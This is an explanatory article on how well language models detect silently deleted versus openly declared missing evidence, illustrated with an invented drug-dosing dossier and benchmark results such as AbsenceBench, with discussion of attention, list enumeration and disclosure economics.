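# Do language models notice silently omitted evidence, or only gaps that are declared?

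## Silent gaps, declared gaps and two reasons for an approval

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now check documents as well as write them. Checking a document involves judging whether its contents are correct, noticing when something is missing, and deciding what to do about it. Researchers have begun to test how well models find missing evidence and how they act once they know it is missing.

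An invented case shows the difficulty. A hospital wants to install a system that calculates drug doses and delivers them through a pump. Before anyone may approve it, the manufacturer has to hand over a dossier with six pieces of evidence:

1. a check that the dosing calculations are correct
2. tests of how accurately the pump delivers the dose
3. a study of nurses using the system
4. documents on its security against tampering
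5. an analysis of its reliability
6. an alarm failure test, in which engineers break a sensor or a loudspeaker on purpose and see whether staff still get a warning

The list follows real practice fairly closely. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, asks makers of infusion pumps for evidence on the same matters in its guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014). The guidance lists "failure to alarm" as a hazard several times, and the possible causes include a failed sensor, a wrongly set threshold and a broken speaker.

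Now suppose the alarm failure test is missing. In version A of the dossier, someone has deleted the test's section, removed it from the table of contents and renumbered the pages, so the dossier looks like a finished document with five sections. In version B, the section contains only one sentence, in which the manufacturer admits that it has not run the test. A model reviews and approves both versions.

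Approving version A may mean something different from approving version B. Version B states the gap, so if the model read that sentence and still approved, it accepted the gap. With version A, the model may have noticed that the alarm test was missing and approved anyway, or it may not have noticed. We can't tell which from a single approval, but a calculation from approval rates over many dossiers can partly distinguish the two.

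The right fix depends on which explanation is true. A model that fails to notice the gap needs a checklist that names the six items and makes it look for each. A stern instruction to approve only safe systems does little for such a model, because it sees no reason for doubt. A model that notices the gap and approves anyway gains nothing from the checklist, since it already knows what is missing. It needs a different standard for approval, such as a rule that no dossier passes without an alarm test result. A strict rule like this can backfire with a model that does not notice silent deletions, because the model will reject version B, which declares the gap, while still approving version A.

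*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes a method for having a language model review assurance cases, with a human in the loop. Assurance cases are the structured arguments that makers of safety-critical systems assemble to get them certified. The FDA has already begun to use AI in reviewing applications to market products, according to *Use Of AI In FDA Inspection Activities*, a June 2026 guest column in Med Device Online.

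### Gaps, noticing and tolerance

Versions A and B both lack needed evidence. Version A has a *silent gap* because nothing in the document indicates that the evidence is missing, while Version B has a *declared gap* because the document includes a statement that it is. "Silent" doesn't imply a motive. A manufacturer may have cut the section to hide a bad result, or a clerk may have lost it while converting the file. The distinction also applies to text that models write, so *Remembered as Brief* (2026) counts silent omissions separately from missing content in general.

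Statisticians have long made the same distinction. The *Missing values* chapter of the textbook R for Data Science uses a table of quarterly stock prices in which the last quarter of 2020 is entered as "NA" and the first quarter of 2021 has no row. The "NA" is an explicit missing value, "the presence of an absence", and the absent row is an implicit one. Safety engineers also mark explicit gaps in Goal Structuring Notation, which draws a safety argument as a diagram of claims with evidence beneath them. A hollow diamond under a claim means that the author has deliberately left it undeveloped. Some cases fall in between. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) cautions that a blank line in a table of claims may leave readers unsure whether the author meant it to be blank or forgot to fill it in. A *placeholder*, a visible marker put where content was removed, is clearer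 than a blank, although it may not tell the reader what was there.

*Noticing* means registering that needed evidence is absent, whatever the model then does. The word describes how a model processes a document and does not imply awareness. Noticing depends on information about what evidence is needed, so a model can process all five sections of version A and notice nothing missing if it has no information that a sixth was required. *Tolerance* means approving or answering after noticing the gap.

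Tolerating a gap can be reasonable, and regulators do it under rules such as the FDA's *Refuse to Accept Policy for 510(k)s* (2022). A 510(k) is the file a manufacturer submits to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Before the review starts, staff check the file against a list, and they should generally refuse it if a required item is absent and the applicant gives no explanation. If the applicant argues that an item does not apply to the device, the file can go forward. Staff may also start the review without a missing item, or ask for it. The bare sentence in version B would be a poor explanation, because it discloses the absence of the test without giving a reason why the pump does not need it. At this stage the FDA accepts the file only for review, and staff assess the quality of the evidence later.

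The other option for a model that notices a gap is *abstention*, which means declining to give a definite answer because the information does not support one. For the dossier, the model would reply that no decision is possible until the alarm test results arrive. Abstention differs from rejection, which is a definite answer.

An *omission* is an error made by leaving content out, and a *commission* is an error made by adding or altering content. Deleting the alarm section is an omission, while changing a warning delay there from 50 seconds to 5 would be a commission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms this way for medical notes, where an omission removes a fact that the consultation established and a commission adds or changes one.

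### The model as reviewer

A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It writes by repeating this prediction, one word or fragment at a time. Further training shapes it to follow instructions, so that a request to review a dossier produces a review.

The *context window* is the greatest amount of text a model can process at once, counting the instructions, the document and its own answer so far. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words and fragments of words. The limit matters for safety files, which can run to several hundred pages. If a hospital's software cuts a long dossier to fit the window, the alarm section may never reach the model, even though the file on the hospital's server is complete. A model can also receive a sentence and make no use of it, so an approval of version B shows tolerance only if the model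 took in the sentence.

Many recent models write out intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. The trace may contain calculation steps, a list of points to check, or a remark that the dossier has no alarm test. If a model makes such a remark and then approves, that is fairly direct evidence of tolerance. A trace without the remark is weaker evidence that the model missed the gap, because models do not necessarily write down everything that affects their answers.

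A model acts as a *judge* when it assesses a text, usually one by a person or another model. It may return a verdict such as "pass" or "fail", a score, or a list of problems. The judges that Fox and colleagues study read the transcript of a medical consultation and a note drafted from it, then flag what is wrong with the note. The model reviewing the dosing system is also a judge, but its task is harder in one respect because it has no transcript to compare the dossier with.

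### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose the hospital asks the model to list what is missing from version A. Two things can go wrong: the model can leave the alarm test off its list, or it can put items on the list that are in the dossier after all. *Recall* is the share of missing items that the model found. *Precision* is the share of the items it reported that really were missing. The *F1 score* combines them:

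F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100%. If the alarm test is the only missing item, a model that lists only that test scores 1. If the model also lists the reliability analysis, which is in the file, recall is still 1 but precision falls to a half, and F1 is 0.67. A model that lists all six items as missing also has perfect recall, but its precision is one sixth and its F1 is 0.29. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), a test in which models list the lines deleted from a text, uses F1 because a model could reach perfect recall by copying out the entire original.

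F1 is of little use on complete dossiers, where there is nothing to find. The right measure there is the *false-alarm rate*, which is how often a reviewer reports a problem in a document that has none. A detection rate means nothing without it. If a model flags 90 of 100 dossiers with the alarm section deleted, but also flags 90 of 100 complete ones, its flags carry no information, because flagging 90% of dossiers at random would do as well.

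Another model flags 40 of the incomplete dossiers and 2 of the complete ones. Its detection rate is less than half as high, but 40 of its 42 flags are correct. Its approvals are less reliable, because 60 of the 158 dossiers it passes (38%) lack the alarm test. A low false-alarm rate therefore gives much more reason to trust a model's objections than its approvals.

The share of dossiers that are incomplete also matters. If only 50 in 1,000 are incomplete, the same model raises 20 correct flags and 19 false ones, so about half its flags waste someone's time. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would raise 95 false flags alongside the 20 correct ones. Fox and colleagues treat 10% as the highest false-alarm rate acceptable in a working system, and they call detection usable only if the detection rate also exceeds the judge's own false-alarm rate by more than chance would explain.

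A model can also flag the right version for the wrong reason. It might reject version A because it thinks the delivery accuracy tests had too few trials, and in a simple tally of flags that would count as detecting the missing alarm section. Asking the model to name the missing item guards against this.

Some experiments instead use *paired discrimination*, in which the judge scores a flawed document and an intact version of it. The measure is the fraction of pairs in which the flawed version scores lower, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. This tests whether a judge responds to the gap at all, but it doesn't reflect practical use, because a hospital that had the intact version would not need the judge.

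### What makes a gap visible

How hard it is to find a missing section depends on what the reviewer can hold the document against.

Nothing in Version A, as described, reveals its gap, so a reviewer can find it only by comparing the version with an *outside standard*, in this case the hospital's list of six items. The reviewer must have that list or know enough about dosing systems to reconstruct it. The SCSC's standard describes this as an open-ended challenge that requires extensive domain knowledge. A checklist supplies that knowledge if it is specific enough. The FDA reports that its older checklists dealt largely with administrative elements and did not address specific content essential to the review, and that it accepted many inadequate files as a result.

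If the table of contents still lists "6. Alarm failure test" after the section is removed, a reader can see the gap from the document itself. The gap is still silent, because no one has said that the section is missing, but two parts of the dossier are now inconsistent. A reference in the text to "the results in section 6" would also make the gap visible. So would a traceability table, which the FDA suggests pump makers use to show that every hazardous situation has a control and that someone has verified each control. Even a reader who knows little about pumps would notice a row for "failure to alarm" with no test beside it. In Goal Structuring Notation, reviewers look for claims with nothing beneath them in an early, fairly mechanical step that software can partly take over.

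The gap may also be visible *against an original copy*. If the hospital has last month's dossier with all six sections, the reviewer can compare the two without knowing anything about alarms. Fu and colleagues test models this way, giving them the full text and the shortened one and asking them to list what was removed.

The gaps that can be found in the stock-price table depend on what it is compared with. Arranging the table by year and quarter leaves an empty cell for the first quarter of 2021, so that gap can be found from the table alone. Telling the software that the records should begin in 2019 exposes four more missing quarters, which could not be found from the table alone because no row mentions 2019. Comparison with another dataset can expose other gaps. For example, R for Data Science matches a list of flights against a list of aircraft and finds 722 planes with no aircraft record.

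People who design forms can turn a silent gap into a declared one. Since October 2023, manufacturers have had to submit nearly all 510(k) files through an electronic template called eSTAR, according to the FDA (2023). FDA Law Blog's *The Rise of eSTAR for Medical Device De Novo Submissions* (2023) explains that these files skip the refuse-to-accept check and get a technical screening instead. A template with a field for each required item puts the outside standard in the document itself, so a missing alarm test would leave an empty box. The dossier in version A has no such box, so a model reviewing it has to supply the sixth item from its own knowledge.

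## Why missing evidence is harder to check than wrong evidence

If the manufacturer had kept the alarm section but changed a warning delay from 50 seconds to 5, a reviewer could still see the wrong figure and question it, look for the raw test data, or ask an engineer whether 5 seconds is plausible. Deleting the section leaves no figure to question. One explanation for why models miss such deletions concerns how they process text, and another applies to any reviewer, including a human.

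### Attention and the missing key

Most language models are *transformers*, neural networks built around an operation called attention. Attention lets a model use information from one part of a text while it processes another. Somewhat simplified, it works like this:

1. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
2. From that vector it computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query encodes what information would be useful at this point in the text, the key encodes what kind of information the token offers, and the value carries the information itself.
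3. The model compares the token's query with the key of every token up to that point. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, so a good match gets a high score.
4. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
5. It averages the values using these weights and passes the result on.

Suppose the model is processing the question "Do staff get a warning when a sensor breaks?" and, for simplicity, each passage of the dossier is one token. The query scores 2 against the passage on the alarm test and 0 against two other passages. When these scores are converted to weights, the alarm passage gets 79% and the others about 11% each. If someone deletes the alarm passage, the other two get 50% each. The weights still add up to 1, and they don't show that a passage was removed.

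Fu and colleagues suggest that models do badly at finding deletions because deleted text has no key for a query to match. They report that models found more deletions when a placeholder marked each one, and they call this initial evidence. Fox and colleagues describe it as confirming the mechanism, which seems too strong. A placeholder supplies a key, but it also shows the model that something is missing and where, which turns a silent gap into a declared one. A human proofreader would presumably do better with placeholders too. Fox and colleagues also point out that a reviewer can't use this remedy, because whoever inserts the placeholder must already know where the gap is.

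A counter-argument is that text missing from the document can still be present elsewhere in the model's input or output. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, the model also receives the full original, so every deleted line has keys there. The model could look for each line of the original in the shortened copy and report the lines that have no match. For version A of the dossier, the model would first have to list the six required items from its own knowledge. Once the words "alarm failure test" are in its reasoning trace, it can search the dossier for them. Fu and colleagues suspect that some models do something similar by reconstructing the original, because those models' reasoning traces were often several times longer than the document.

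Experiments on much simpler networks show that attention can handle this kind of comparison. In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer with a single attention layer can take some members of a fixed set as input and output the missing ones. In a simplified version of their solution, every member starts with a score of 0, and each one in the input lowers its own score. If the set were the six items of the dossier, the five in version A would lower their own scores, and the alarm test would have the highest score despite having no key of its own.

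This solution works less well on long inputs because attention takes averages. With five items in the input, each one lowers its own score by a fifth of a point, and with 100 items by only a hundredth. Zsámboki and colleagues prove that the guaranteed margin between absent and present items shrinks as the input grows, and they find that rescaling the attention layer's output helps. Large language models have had trouble with long lists too. In *Attention Overflow* (2024), models had to suggest an item missing from a list, and at around 100 items they began to repeat ones already on it. The paper's tentative explanation is that the model has to compare each candidate with all the listed items at once.

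Networks can also learn to respond directly to an absence. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) searched image classifiers for artificial neurons that become more active when a particular feature is absent. Such a neuron needs a source of activation and a negative connection from a separate feature detector, which suppresses the neuron when the feature appears. One of their examples is a classifier that recognizes an Irish setter partly by the absence of snouts typical of other breeds.

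The strong version of the hypothesis, that this kind of network cannot represent an absence, is therefore wrong. But in both studies the network already represents the missing thing internally, either as a member of a fixed set or as a feature with its own detector. A model reviewing version A has no fixed set of required evidence unless it produces one. A direct test would have to examine the internals of a large language model while it processes a document with a deleted passage, and neither study does this. Until someone runs that test, the hypothesis is a plausible explanation of why models overlook gaps by default, and it suggests making the model write down what it expects to find as a remedy.

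### Certifying that a list is complete

Listing the evidence to expect is itself a problem, and would be even for a reviewer without an attention mechanism. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that a reviewer can question only the items it can name.

Suppose a hospital might require nine kinds of evidence for a dosing system. Version A includes five of them. The other four are the alarm failure test, a battery test, a drop test and a test for radio interference. The reviewer doesn't know which of the nine the hospital requires, or how many. It can ask an expert who is always right, but only three times.

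The reviewer needs only one question to find out that the hospital does not require the security documents, because that section is in the dossier and the reviewer can point to it. Making sure that nothing is missing takes more questions. Suppose the reviewer asks about the battery, drop and radio tests, and the expert says each time that the hospital does not require them. These answers are as consistent with a dossier that lacks a required alarm test as with a complete one. A fourth question would settle this, but by then the reviewer would have gone through every candidate, which amounts to drawing up the full list itself.

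Chen and colleagues stress that this limit applies to people as much as to machines. The reviewer can't *certify* that nothing is missing, but may still notice a gap. Someone who knows infusion pumps, for example, would probably ask about alarms first. Extra information also helps. If the hospital says it requires six items, the reviewer knows that version A is one short, but not which item is missing.

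How much the limit matters in practice depends on how well models can produce the full list. Chen and colleagues gave models 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one condition the model listed every word that fit the rule, and in the other it answered yes or no for one word at a time. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Model | Listing all matching words | Judging one word at a time |
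|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Without reasoning, every model was better at judging words separately than at listing them, even though all the candidate words were in front of it. The answer format explains part of this gap. When a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had to tick a box or leave it blank for each word, its listing score rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below the 0.76 it reached by judging words separately. Training models to give short, helpful answers doesn't seem to be the cause, since a 7-billion-parameter model without that training listed about as well as its trained counterpart.

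Chen and colleagues asked three of the Qwen models to write the rule as a short Python function, then ran the function on the words. The F1 score was about 0.99, so the models clearly had the rule. The score is not very impressive, because the prompt contained the rule and the models only had to restate it, but it does show that their difficulty was in producing the whole set in one pass.

Reasoning nearly removes the difficulty on this task, probably because the model can apply the rule to each word in its trace before it answers. This fits the counter-argument to the attention hypothesis, which is that the model finds most items once it compares them one by one.

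Reasoning is less dependable when no short rule defines the set. Chen and colleagues had models write tests for computer programs from a description of what each program should do. Good tests accept every correct program, but the Qwen models' tests accepted only 19 to 42% of correct programs, mostly because the models got the expected outputs wrong or invented requirements. Reasoning raised Opus 4.8's F1 score on this task from 0.65 to 0.86, but it did not help GPT-5.1. Discarding every test suite that rejected a known correct program made the remaining suites far more reliable, but it eliminated most of them.

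The dossier seems closer to this case than to the double letters. No short rule generates the six items a dosing system needs, so a reasoning model may not produce the right checklist unaided.

Asking the same model repeatedly may not be enough to find missing items. Chen and colleagues pooled ten attempts at a list and had the model check each entry. The pooled lists contained at most 55% of the true members, and the checked lists were no better overall than a single attempt. One contrary finding comes from Konstantinou and colleagues, whose work Chen and colleagues discuss. They found that models were better at writing the expected result of a software test than at judging whether such results were correct. But writing one correct item is much easier than listing all of them.

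Chen and colleagues also tested how well models review lists of synonyms, which were based on the dictionary database WordNet. They added two wrong words to a list, removed two right ones, or left it intact, then had a model propose corrections. The Qwen model with 7 billion parameters caught 71% of the wrong additions but restored only 10% of the removed words. The 14-billion-parameter model caught 86% of the additions and restored 15% of the removed words.

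The largest Qwen model restored 38% of the removed words, mostly because it was more likely to add words to any list. It proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each intact list, compared with about one for the smaller models.

Whether words are synonyms is partly a matter of opinion, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1 on the 15-word lists, where the rule decides every case. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the additions and 64% of the omissions, but it also proposed removing something from 64% of the intact lists and adding something to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarm rates (before rounding) leaves 0.30 for additions and 0.09 for omissions. The 95% confidence interval for omissions runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so this experiment does not establish that GPT-5.1 detected omissions beyond its general tendency to add words. The correction is rough, since restoring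 the particular word that someone removed is harder than adding any word, but the uncorrected 64% makes GPT-5.1's detection of omissions look much better than it was.

A review process with this bias removes some wrong entries from a list each round but leaves the omissions, so the list becomes more precise without becoming more complete. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a commercial system that produced school exercises, where an automatic grader attributed 316 faulty answer lists to omissions and 33 to wrong entries. The ratio is only suggestive, because the grader repeated its "fail" verdicts on this type of exercise just 25% of the time.

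Incomplete answer lists also do harm when developers use them to train other models, because correct answers missing from the list go unrewarded. On a number task, a model that Chen and colleagues trained with a machine-written list reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for one trained with the complete list. The difference is small, but the machine-written list was already nearly complete.

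### What silence tells a reader

Once a reviewer notices a gap, the gap is itself evidence. A manufacturer with an excellent alarm test would normally want to show it, so the absence of the test suggests that something may be wrong.

Economists worked out this argument for sellers who know more than their buyers. Sanford Grossman developed it in a 1981 paper on warranties and product quality, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers will expect any information a seller withholds to be unfavorable. Suppose products have a quality from 1 to 5, all equally common, and sellers can either prove their product's quality or stay silent. If everyone stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better by disclosing. The remaining silent products would average 2, so sellers with a 3 would disclose as well. That would lower the average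 to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also disclose. Only sellers with a 1 would then stay silent, and buyers would correctly infer their products' quality. Economists call this *unraveling*.

The conclusion assumes that sellers can prove what they disclose, that disclosure costs little, that buyers know the seller has the information, and that buyers draw the right inference from silence. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarizes how the result weakens when these conditions fail. If disclosure is costly, sellers with middling products may keep quiet. If buyers are unsure whether the seller has any information, silence can look like ignorance. In some cases, though, costs matter less than economists once thought. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure can survive them, for example when extreme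 outcomes are fairly common.

People often infer too little from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 324 participants play a version of this game for 45 rounds. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones.

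In theory, a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1. Receivers who got no feedback between rounds guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average. Guessing above 1 was partly justified, because senders with a 2 reported it less than half the time, so a hidden number was not always a 1. But the guesses were too high even allowing for that, and senders with a 2 did better by hiding it. When receivers learned the true number after every round, their average guess fell to 1.9 and play eventually approached the theoretical prediction. Neither playing both roles nor seeing overall statistics on what senders had disclosed had this effect.

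These receivers knew about the gap because the instructions told them that an empty message meant the sender had chosen not to report. Their mistake was in how they interpreted the silence. Outside the laboratory, people may not notice a gap at all. A moviegoer, for example, may never notice that a film has no reviews. Jin and colleagues cite research on film studios that release weaker films without showing them to critics first, and audiences don't seem to take the missing reviews fully into account.

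For the dossier, we can put numbers on the inference with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. The numbers are invented. Out of 100 manufacturers that have run the alarm failure test, 20 got a bad result and 80 a good one. Manufacturers with a bad result leave the test out of the dossier 80% of the time. Those with a good result leave it out 10% of the time, for example because of a filing error. That makes 16 silent dossiers that hide a bad result and 8 whose result was good:

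P(bad result | silence) = 16 / (16 + 8) = 67%

Silence has raised the chance of a bad result from 20% to 67%. In version B, the manufacturer truthfully writes that it has not run the test. If its reasons had nothing to do with how the alarm was likely to perform, the statement is not evidence about the alarm, and the chance that the alarm would fail the test stays at 20%.

The size of the difference depends on why sections go missing. If clerks lose good and bad results equally often, a missing section isn't evidence either way, and the figure for version A is also 20%. The difference also shrinks if some manufacturers never ran the test. If another 100 manufacturers didn't run it and don't mention it, and 20 of their systems would have failed, then 124 dossiers omit the test. Of those, 36 are for systems that failed or would fail, so the chance of failure falls to 29%.

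The figure for version B can also be too low. Jin and colleagues mention theoretical work on sellers who avoid collecting data so that no one can later ask for it. A manufacturer that expects a bad result has the same reason to skip the test. It could also run the test, dislike the result and write "not run". A reader has little protection against this, because it is hard to prove that a result does not exist. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies this as a common reason for unraveling to fail, since readers are unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has none.

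With those reservations, a silent gap that a reviewer has noticed can deserve more suspicion than a declared one, which affects how we should judge an approval. Using the invented numbers, a model that noticed the missing alarm test in version A and approved anyway would be accepting a 67% chance of a bad result, more than three times the risk in version B.

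## Deleted passages and buried passages in long documents

A reviewer can draw conclusions from missing evidence only after noticing that it is missing. AbsenceBench, which Fu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, tests whether models notice deleted passages. The conditions are easier than in version A of the dossier because the model can compare the shortened copy with the original.

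### Finding deleted lines

AbsenceBench contains 4,302 items, and each shortened copy lacks about 10% of the original's lines or numbers. The documents come from three domains:

- poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, where the model has to help a student who may have skipped lines while reciting
- sequences of numbers in rising, falling or random order
- code changes from GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit code, where the model has to help a developer who may have lost lines while tidying up a change

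A reader can detect some missing numbers from the edited copy alone. In the sequence 117, 125, 129, 133, the steps of four show that 121 is missing. To detect what is missing from a poem, the reader usually needs the original.

The inputs are short by current standards, averaging about 5,000 tokens including both versions of the document. Every model in the study had a context window of roughly 32,000 tokens or more.

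Suppose a copy of a 100-line poem is missing ten lines. A model lists twelve lines as missing and is right about eight. Its precision is 8/12, or 0.67, its recall is 8/10, or 0.80, and its F1 score is 0.73. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in the study, had an F1 score of about 0.73 on poems. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for some of the models.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
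|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 79.3 | 85.2 | 26.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

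The best average was 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code changes. Fu and colleagues note that a simple program could solve all of these tasks. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide an out-of-place sentence in a long text and ask the model to find it. Mixtral's result is particularly striking because it scored perfectly on a test of this kind at the same length.

Reasoning helped only a little. It raised the average score of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 7.6 percentage points and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 2.7, but it slightly lowered Claude's score on poems. It also made the models write about 8,000 extra tokens per item, which is more than the whole input.

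Models found insertions much more easily than deletions. Fu and colleagues added lines to the poems and code changes instead of removing lines, then asked three models to list the additions. F1 was about 99.5% on poems for all three models and between 86.2% and 97.1% on code changes. The same models scored an average of 56.9 percentage points lower on deletions.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The inserted lines came from Harry Potter, and the models' instructions described them as related to its characters. A line about Hogwarts stands out in an old poem or a piece of code, so a model can find it without looking at the original. A fairer test would insert lines by the same poet. If someone changed a warning delay in the dossier from 50 seconds to 5, the new figure would not stand out in this way.

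Models also tended to score lower when fewer lines were missing, especially from poems and number sequences, when Fu and colleagues varied the share of deleted lines between 0 and 50%. They suggest that heavy deletion often removes several lines in a row, and that a model can copy out a continuous block more easily than scattered single lines.

The way F1 is calculated may explain some of this effect. Suppose a model always finds 80% of the missing lines and always lists five lines by mistake. Its F1 is 0.84 when 50 lines are missing (40 correct, 5 wrong) but 0.57 when only 5 are missing (4 correct, 5 wrong). Whatever its cause, the pattern is a problem for document review, because a real file is more likely to lack one section than half its contents.

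Performance also fell when Fu and colleagues put the task description after the two documents instead of before them. On poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 dropped from 78.8% to 66.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick's dropped from 48.7% to 36.6%. When the task description comes first, a model can use it while processing the documents. For the dossier, this suggests putting the list of required evidence before the document.

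### What a marker gives away

Fu and colleagues tried two placeholders, a row of ten underlines and a marker that read "missing line". The table shows the average F1 scores.

| Model | No marker | Ten underlines | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |

On code changes, the "missing line" marker raised Claude's score from 35.7% to 64.9%. This was a larger gain than reasoning produced, and it didn't require thousands of extra tokens.

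A marker shows where a gap is, and in AbsenceBench the location is almost enough to identify what is missing. If the copy reads 117, marker, 125, the model can look up 117 in the original and report the number after it. Without the marker, it has to compare the two sequences in full to find where they differ.

This is the closest AbsenceBench comes to comparing silent and declared gaps, but the analogy is loose. The sentence in version B of the dossier is more informative than a marker because it names the missing test. If version A ended with "missing section", a reviewer without the original would know that the dossier was incomplete, but not that the alarm test was missing.

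AbsenceBench also hints at the omissions in the condition without markers, by telling the model that lines may be missing and asking it to list them. It therefore measures how well a model finds gaps when it has been told to look for them. A hospital that asks a model whether to approve version A gives it no such hint.

Nor does the test include a set of intact copies, so it gives no false-alarm rate for complete documents.

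### Results since the first test

Fu and colleagues list further limits. They deleted whole lines or numbers, which is simpler than removing a step from an argument or a piece of evidence for a claim. They always supplied the original, tried only two prompts, and did not calculate error bars. They also warn that solving AbsenceBench would not by itself show that a model handles omissions well.

That warning has become more relevant. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) propose a standard format for describing AI tests. To check whether such descriptions are good enough to work from, they had a coding agent rebuild several tests, including AbsenceBench. They then ran Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, on 3,278 AbsenceBench items. With the original prompts, it scored 98.6% on poems, 100% on numbers and 44.7% on code changes.

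Claude 4 Sonnet's code score is only slightly above the old maximum of 40% because the model raised many false alarms. It found 99.9% of the missing lines of code, but it listed 13 lines per item on average when fewer than 4 were missing, so only 29% of its reports were correct.

The model may have had trouble telling which lines counted. A code change includes unchanged lines for context, and the original prompt tells the model to ignore them. When Benjelloun and colleagues used a more general prompt, the lists doubled to 26 lines per item and F1 fell to 23.4%. The 2025 F1 scores don't show whether earlier models failed in the same way or overlooked gaps.

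Execution also strongly affected the rerun's results. In the first attempt with the original prompts, F1 over all items together was only 71.3%, because the model stopped following instructions properly on long prompts. Benjelloun and colleagues then split the work into batches of 80, checked that each batch came back complete and in order, and reran some batches. F1 rose to 96.1% with the same model and questions. Some of Claude 4 Sonnet's lead over the models in the original study may therefore come from more careful execution.

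Scores for newer models are hard to find. In June 2026, the leaderboard on AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* page still had Gemini 2.5 Flash at the top and listed 14 models, the same number as the original study. Given Claude 4 Sonnet's results, the poem and number tests are probably too easy to show differences between current models. A model that can run code could also use a file-comparison program to find every deleted line. Neither doing well on these tests nor running a file comparison would help much with version A of the dossier.

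Some newer work tests for omitted meaning instead of omitted lines. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) looks for facts that a summary has left out. Suppose a meeting transcript gives a launch date in May. The method changes the transcript's date to August and uses a language model to measure how much less probable the summary becomes. If the summary mentions May, it now contradicts the transcript, and its probability should fall sharply. If the summary leaves the date out, its probability should hardly change, which is the sign of an omission.

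The test set had 80 pairs, each with one case where the summary covered the fact and one where it didn't. Given a random case of each kind, the method would rank them correctly 76 to 83% of the time, depending on which of four open-weight models it used, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful but far from reliable. The method also needs the source text and the particular fact to check, so it could not reveal that version A lacks an alarm test.

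Fu and colleagues expected omissions to be harder to find without an original to compare against, and Fox and colleagues have since studied that case using medical notes.

### Evidence in the middle of a long text

Version B includes a sentence declaring the gap, but the model still has to find and use that sentence, which may be difficult if it is on page 150 of 300.

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the stack. In another test, models had to find the value for a given key in a long list of key-value pairs. Accuracy tended to be highest when the information was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle, though some models did the lookup task perfectly.

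In later tests, the position where models did worst varied. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with facts near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start.

The effect of position also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), accuracy on tasks about words and paragraphs was lowest in the middle of the text, but most models did best there when they had to fill a gap with the right sentence. The paper attributes the sentence-task result to shallow cues, such as overlapping words, so it is not good evidence that the models understood the middle of the text.

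Researchers disagree about how fundamental the problem is. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that the weak middle follows inevitably from the structure of transformers and is present before any training. In a network with half a billion parameters, the first 100 steps of training made the middle relatively weaker. But 100 steps is a tiny part of a normal training run, and the paper leaves open whether special training could remove the weakness.

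Other results suggest that training can at least reduce models' difficulty with information in the middle of long inputs. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on more long texts. At first, the model was especially poor at predicting answers that depended on a sentence 30 to 80% of the way through the input. With more training, these predictions improved substantially.

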